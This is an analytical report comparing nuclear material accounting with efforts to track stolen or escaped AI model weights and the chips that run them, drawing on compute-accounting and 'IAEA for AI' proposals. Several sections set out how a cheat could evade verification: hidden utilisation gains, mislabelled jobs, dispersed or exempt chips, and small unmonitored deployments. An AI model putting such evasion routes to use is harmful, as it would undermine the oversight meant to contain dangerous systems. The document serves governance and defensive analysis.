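| Number of holders | Chance that no copy survives if $p = 99\%$ | Expected number who keep a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 |

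For a 95% chance that all 1,000 holders delete the model, each holder's probability of deleting it, $p$, would have to be about 99.995%, or roughly one failure in 19,500 holders. No known takedown or treaty has come close to that rate.

Real holders don't act independently, and some are more cooperative than others. If a court orders all the employees of one company to delete a file, they may well all comply, so the chance of success is higher than the formula gives. But one determined holder can make success unlikely even if everyone else cooperates. If 99 holders each delete with 99.9% probability and a foreign intelligence service does so with only 5% probability, the chance that no copy survives is about 4.5%, mostly because of the intelligence service.

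Recovering most of what was stolen reduces the danger much more with plutonium than with model weights. If thieves take 80 kg of plutonium, or ten significant quantities, and police recover 99% of it, the remaining 0.8 kg is a tenth of a significant quantity. That is less than the 1 kg that NRDC thought a highly capable state would need for even a one-kiloton bomb. If investigators delete 99% of 1,000 stolen copies of a model, ten complete copies remain, and anyone who holds one can duplicate it to replace the other 990.

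Reducing the number of holders still has some value. Ten people are less likely than a thousand to include someone who will use the model for an attack, and investigators can watch ten people more closely. However, the people who ignore a request to delete are probably more dangerous than average, because a criminal who makes money from the model is less likely to delete it than a hobbyist who downloaded it out of curiosity. Removing 99% of the copies may therefore remove much less than 99% of the danger.

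### When would safeguards end?

The IAEA can stop accounting for nuclear material once it is consumed, too diluted to matter for safeguards, or practicably irrecoverable. For instance, a waste process may trap a little plutonium in material from which extracting it would be impractical. The additional protocol still requires states to report the location and any further processing of certain waste after safeguards on it have ended.

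Model weights cannot be consumed as nuclear material can, because answering a million questions leaves the file unchanged. They can be partly "diluted" by adding enough random noise to make the model useless, and an inspector could confirm this by testing that file. A drive that has passed a reliable erasure test could count as practicably irrecoverable. A regime could then remove the drive from its register of copies, but the test would not show what had happened to the model's other copies.

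The IAEA team in South Africa considered a weapon component destroyed only if, among other things, nobody could reconstitute it faster or more economically than they could redesign or rebuild it. This standard is also useful for a single file of model weights. Overwriting the whole drive meets it, but ordinary deletion does not, because recovering the file from the drive costs almost nothing compared with training the model again.

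Applied to the model itself, the standard would prevent anyone from declaring an escaped model destroyed while a copy might still exist, because copying a surviving file will practically always be cheaper than retraining the model. Those keeping the accounts would need a different reason to close them, such as that the model was already public or that newer public models could do everything it could. The EU's code of practice ends its security commitment in the first case and doesn't apply it in the second. Closing the accounts on those grounds would mean admitting that further control serves little purpose, whereas the IAEA ends safeguards on nuclear material because the material is no longer usable.

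## Could a regime count the computers that run the copies?

A stolen model on an unplugged drive is nearly impossible to find, but it is useless until someone loads it onto AI chips. Chips have some of the properties that make uranium countable. Each chip is in one place at a time. It can do a limited number of operations an hour, so a chip running a stolen model isn't doing other work. Its owner can't copy it and has to get more chips from someone who makes, sells or rents them.

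Few companies can make the most advanced chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary that opposes an "IAEA for AI", acknowledges that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates their production and relies on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML.

Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" often want it to monitor both chips and model weights. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, describes inspectors who would visit large data centres to check that no chips are going missing and nobody is taking weights out on thumb drives. An ordinary inventory would reveal missing chips but not copied weights. Inspectors would also have to know what the chips are doing, because a chip running a stolen model looks the same as one forecasting the weather.

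### Checking declared and undeclared work

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, propose compute accounting. Inspectors would measure how much AI computing an organisation does and check that declared work explains nearly all of it. The proposal starts from the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations, and gives inspectors four things to establish:

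- The organisation did the work it declared, in the way it declared.
- That work follows the rules. For example, a model has passed a required safety test.
- Known data centres are not doing large amounts of undeclared work.
- Nobody has hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips, large enough to matter.

A party that wants to cheat needs only one weak point in the regime. If inspectors would catch secret work in a known data centre 95% of the time but would find a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, the party would do better to build a hidden one.

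A spy agency with a stolen model could try to get around these checks by running the model at a declared site and describing the work as something else. Inspectors could re-run a random sample of the declared jobs on computers they trust. If 2% of the jobs are false and every re-run of a false job exposes it, 200 re-runs have a 98% chance of finding at least one. In practice, a re-run of an honestly declared job may not reproduce the original result exactly, and a cheat may be able to prepare data that pass the test without doing the declared work. The agency could also declare the stolen model as its own. The accounts would then balance, and inspectors would need a fingerprint test to show where the model came from.

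Baker and colleagues compare chips with other resources that AI developers need. They ask how specific each resource is to large-scale AI, since inspectors who track a specialised resource have to look into fewer unrelated activities. They also ask how much physical space each resource takes up, since bulky things are harder to hide.

| Resource | Specialised for large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
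|---|---|---|
| High-end AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

The comparison doesn't include weights, but they would presumably score about the same as algorithms, which are very specialised and very small. Electricity comes closest to chips. Large AI data centres often have their own substations, and their power use is unusually concentrated. But power stations also supply everyone else, and an owner can spread chips over many buildings to make their power use less noticeable.

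### The chip balance

For a known data centre, the balance is

$$U = C - D,$$

where $C$ is the capacity available, $D$ is the capacity that declared and verified work explains, and $U$ is what remains unexplained. A convenient unit is the chip-hour, one chip running for one hour.

Running a stolen model leaves a gap in this balance, unlike the material balance for weights, where a secret copy left out two entries that cancelled each other. If someone spends 1,000 chip-hours on the model, $C$ includes those hours because inspectors counted the chips, but no declared work explains them. Inspectors can notice the unexplained hours without recognising the model, even if the thief has encrypted the file, renamed it or rounded its weights.

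$C$ is fairly easy to measure. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and electricity meters can show which chips were active. $D$ is harder. A developer might declare a training run as a number of arithmetic operations, which inspectors have to convert into hours:

$$D = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per chip-hour} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

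Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the hardware, the software and the job.

Suppose each chip can do at most $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations an hour, and the developer declares a run of $1.037 \times 10^{25}$ operations. At 40% utilisation, the run takes all 7.2 million chip-hours, so $U$ is zero. If the developer's engineers have secretly reached 42%, the run takes about 6.86 million. The remaining 4.8% equals 476 chips running all month, but inspectors who still assume 40% will not see it.

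To be safe, inspectors could assume 50% utilisation. An honest developer that achieves 40% could then explain only 80% of its chip-hours and would look guilty. Inspectors at a plutonium plant face the same choice between missed losses and false alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best utilisation developers can achieve in practice and helping honest developers reach it.

Inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from the power the chips draw, but the power needed per operation depends on the type of arithmetic, the cooling and the weather. The speed of Meta's Llama 3 training varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. During training, chips also often repeat a calculation because that is faster than fetching the old result from memory, and a cheat could pass off secret work as repetition. Inspectors could also compare the pattern of power use and data traffic over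 time with the pattern expected from the declared job. This might reveal a secret improvement in efficiency, unless the cheat can do the job in fewer hours and keep the pattern the same.

Given these uncertainties, explaining 98% of a cluster's capacity would be a very good result.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" rather than relying on any one of these measurements. Each layer could in principle cover all four checks by itself, so several together would provide backup.

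| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run, or refuse forbidden work | Current chips are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Vetted devices record samples of the data that chips exchange | The best versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Meters track power and similar signals, and trusted computers re-run samples of work | Large margins of error |
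| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely, perhaps for a reward | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | States use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other states can't easily check the findings |

Security features in chips would give inspectors the most exact information about a chip's activity, because they would not have to infer it from outside. But hardware flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors could instead add taps and sensors to existing chips, though for small margins of error they might need one device per chip, or millions in total.

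The last three layers need little new technology, and they work best when many people are involved. Published contributor lists have 287 names for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it (an invented figure), the chance of at least one report is about 94% with 287 people but only 5% with five. A secret project to train a frontier model might well need hundreds of people, but a handful of engineers could run a stolen copy.

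The technical layers still need a lot of research. Nobody has a complete method for using the traffic between chips to confirm that a cluster did only the work its owner declared. Inspectors also need tests for code and data designed to fool a re-run, and better predictions of how fast a given job should run and how much power it should use. Engineers would have to design the sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, and build small computing centres that two rival states could both trust. To rely on features inside a chip, inspectors would need a way to scan the chip and confirm that it matches its published design.

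Baker and colleagues found that most of these problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of secure devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a broader set of hardware mechanisms. They think a cheat could probably get around the technical layers until this research makes substantial progress. The layers closest to ready therefore depend on people revealing what they know, and these layers are the least likely to expose a small group with a stolen model.

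### What could 200 spare chips run?

Suppose inspectors can't account for 2% of a 10,000-chip cluster, the equivalent of 200 chips. If each copy of a model needs eight chips to run, that would be enough to run 25 copies at once.

Eight chips is a realistic number for running a large model in 2026, at least with the newest chips. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released openly in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored at about four bits. At 4.25 bits each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300 or eight AMD MI355X chips as the easiest setup. Eight MI355X chips together have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, which leaves room for users' working data.

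Older chips have less memory, so the model needs more of them. Nvidia's deployment guide *Kimi-K3* lists configurations with 16 GB200 chips or 32 H200 chips for one instance. The user report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes running the model on only 16 H200 chips, each holding about 103 gigabytes of weights. According to Northflank, a hosting company, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for production use and has not published a minimum.

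| Hardware for one instance of Kimi K3 | Instances on 200 chips |
|---|---|
| 8 B300 or MI355X | 25 |
| 16 GB200, or 16 H200 in the user report | 12 |
| 32 H200 | 6 |
| 64 chips, as recommended for production | 3 |

A thief with few users doesn't need a production setup, so the figure of three is probably too low for an intelligence service.

Twenty-five instances are far too few for a popular service. Suppose each instance produces 2,000 tokens a second across all its users, a moderate rate chosen for illustration. The 25 would then produce about 4.3 billion tokens a day. In early 2024, OpenAI produced 100 billion words a day, or about 150 billion tokens, which would take about 870 instances and 7,000 chips at this rate. A company serving that many customers with a stolen model would leave thousands of chips unaccounted for.

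An attack might need much less. If one instance could serve 50 agents at once (another invented figure), the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face would need only 14 instances on 112 chips, which would fit within the unexplained 2%.

Compute accounting is meant to find larger operations than this. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. Two thousand chips running for 60 days provide 2.88 million chip-hours. One eight-chip instance uses about 70,000 chip-hours a year, so it would take about 41 years to reach that total. Such a regime could limit mass use of an escaped copy but could not prevent someone from running a single instance.

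Baker and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that a frontier model may be dangerous even in small-scale use. They also see an advantage in the high threshold, because governments would have less reason to intrude on small users. Of the six layers, they think only chip features and network taps might work for small deployments. These could help keep copies in custody on monitored chips, but they wouldn't reveal an escaped copy running on eight unmonitored chips.

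### Smuggled chips

Inspectors can calculate the balance only for chips they know about. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. They point out that a secret site may be hard to spot, and that many small sites can increasingly work together as one large one. The supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

In the simplest version, inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. Chips might also prove their location by answering signals from servers at known places. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 200 km from the server, provided nobody has stolen its signing key.

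Counting works better for chips than for drives that might hold a copy, because inspectors can check a much smaller share of the chips. Under the IAEA's sampling formula, they would have to check 189 of 210 drives for a 90% chance of finding one extra copy. If 200 of 10,000 chips are missing, they would have to check only about 115 places in the racks for the same chance of finding at least one gap. If just eight are missing, they would have to check about 2,500.

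There are so many chips that losing even a small fraction would be serious. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. If 0.1% of them vanished, about 4,000 chips would be unaccounted for, enough to run 500 copies of a model that needs eight chips. A regime would also have to find chips sold before it began. Baker and colleagues think this would be difficult, though inspectors could perhaps confirm the location and owner of many of them.

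Chips do get past American export controls. AI Frontiers refers to reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China. Smuggled chips are still less of a problem than leaked weights in one way. If customs officers stop 90% of the chips, the smugglers get only a tenth of the computing power they wanted, whereas a single leaked copy of the weights can be duplicated for everyone who wants it. Smuggled chips also need power, cooling and repairs, and they eventually wear out.

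A thief may not need to smuggle chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that users of small quantities could be exempt from tracking, but 250 exempt owners with eight chips each would have 2,000 in total, and each owner could run a separate instance of a stolen model. The owners wouldn't need fast connections to one another, as they would for training. Someone could also rent eight chips from a cloud company. Baker and colleagues propose that cloud companies report their customers' violations, and that a failure to report could suggest complicity. This would give the companies a reason to look for violations, but a single customer with eight chips would probably fall below any threshold for large-scale use.

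### Falling hardware needs

A regime shouldn't just count chips. Kimi K3 needs eight of the newest chips but 16 or 32 older ones, so a data centre that replaces its hardware can run more copies with the same number of chips. Inspectors would have to track memory and speed as well.

Smaller models need less hardware. Nvidia's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* describes a version of DeepSeek's large V4 Pro model running on eight H200 chips, half the number in the smallest H200 setup described for Kimi K3. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, the smaller V4 Flash can run on four chips, or on one in a DGX Station workstation. The 200 spare chips could therefore run 50 instances of V4 Flash on ordinary servers, or 200 if each chip were as large as the workstation's.

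V4 Flash is a different model from V4 Pro, so these numbers don't show how fast the hardware needed for a given ability is falling. If the number of chips needed halved every year, then in three years a model as capable as one that needs eight chips today would need only one. To keep the number of possible secret instances at 25, inspectors would have to reduce the unexplained share of the cluster from 2% to 0.25%. The stolen file shrinks only if someone compresses it, but its holder can run it on fewer chips as chips improve.

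Baker and colleagues accept that a regime probably can't prevent violations forever at any fixed level of computing or ability. They see verification as a way to oversee the newest models while governments prepare defences before the same abilities become widespread. If governments needed more time, they could limit how many chips companies make or buy, at considerable cost.

### Counting agents instead

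fissionstack, in *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, proposes counting running AI agents. Each agent would have a permanent identity, a record of what it can do and a record of which agents it came from. The accounts would change when someone creates an agent, splits one into two, merges two into one or retires one:

$$\text{agents at the end} = \text{agents at the start} + \text{created} + \text{splits} - \text{merges} - \text{retired}$$

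This seems more useful than a list of files for a company that wants to know what its systems are doing. A nuclear regulator could ask which agent had checked a safety document and whether anyone had changed it since.

A register of agents has the same weakness as a register of weights, because someone can split an agent without declaring the new one. Inspectors could detect the extra agent by the chip time it uses, so they would need to count chips as well as agents. An escaped copy would produce agents that nobody had registered.

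### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and looks for equivalents in model development and computing. Krawec doesn't take a side on whether the world needs a similar agency for AI.

One of these tools is the physical inventory listing, in which an operator itemises all the nuclear material in an area. Krawec proposes a counterpart for data centres, a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" that would list chips, other processors, memory, storage devices, networking equipment and cooling systems. The report would cover the drives that might hold a model but not the files on them.

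Krawec rates the feasibility of mandatory hardware reports as low for now, because a central body would need the power to demand them. Voluntary reporting by developers gets a medium rating, and a shared database of public information gets a high one, since researchers could build it without anyone's permission. These ratings measure only how easily people could put each tool into practice. A public database would be unlikely to reveal a spy agency's stolen model, and hardware reports would be much more useful for finding the chips that run it.

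Critics doubt that the nuclear model fits AI. AI Frontiers describes the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control an ingredient that others can't get elsewhere. The commentary argues that AI has no such ingredient. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, Chinese companies may learn to make equivalents, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. The commentary recommends standards bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, as better models.

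In *AI and the A-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Klyman and Piliero are more positive about chips. They note that the supply is finite and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of it, so governments could restrict who builds the most advanced models. But they consider it almost impossible to stop a finished model from spreading. They point out that a state can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so inspectors can look for those activities. No similar activity distinguishes a model that designs medicines from one that designs poisons.

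One proposal is to limit what states do with AI. Precedents include the 2015 pledge by the American and Chinese presidents not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, and a US-Soviet agreement on dangerous manoeuvres at sea. States could promise to give notice of large training runs or dangerous incidents. Such promises don't require anyone to find every copy of a model, which is an advantage after weights have escaped. But they don't bind criminals, and a state can break them secretly if others can't tell who carried out an attack.

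Defenders of verification can reply that the critics set too high a standard. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that there are workable ways to verify some agreements, and that research now can reduce their cost and the security concerns they raise. They also acknowledge severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. Chip controls don't have to last forever if the aim is to gain a few years at the frontier. But for an escaped copy, those years help only against uses that need many chips.

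AI Frontiers also objects that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves. This is a good argument against treating every model like a bomb, but it may favour compute accounting, which could tolerate small gaps. A plant that separated 8,000 kg of plutonium and lost track of 2% would be missing 160 kg, or 20 significant quantities. A regime that lost track of 2% of the world's AI chips would still prevent most large-scale use of a stolen model.
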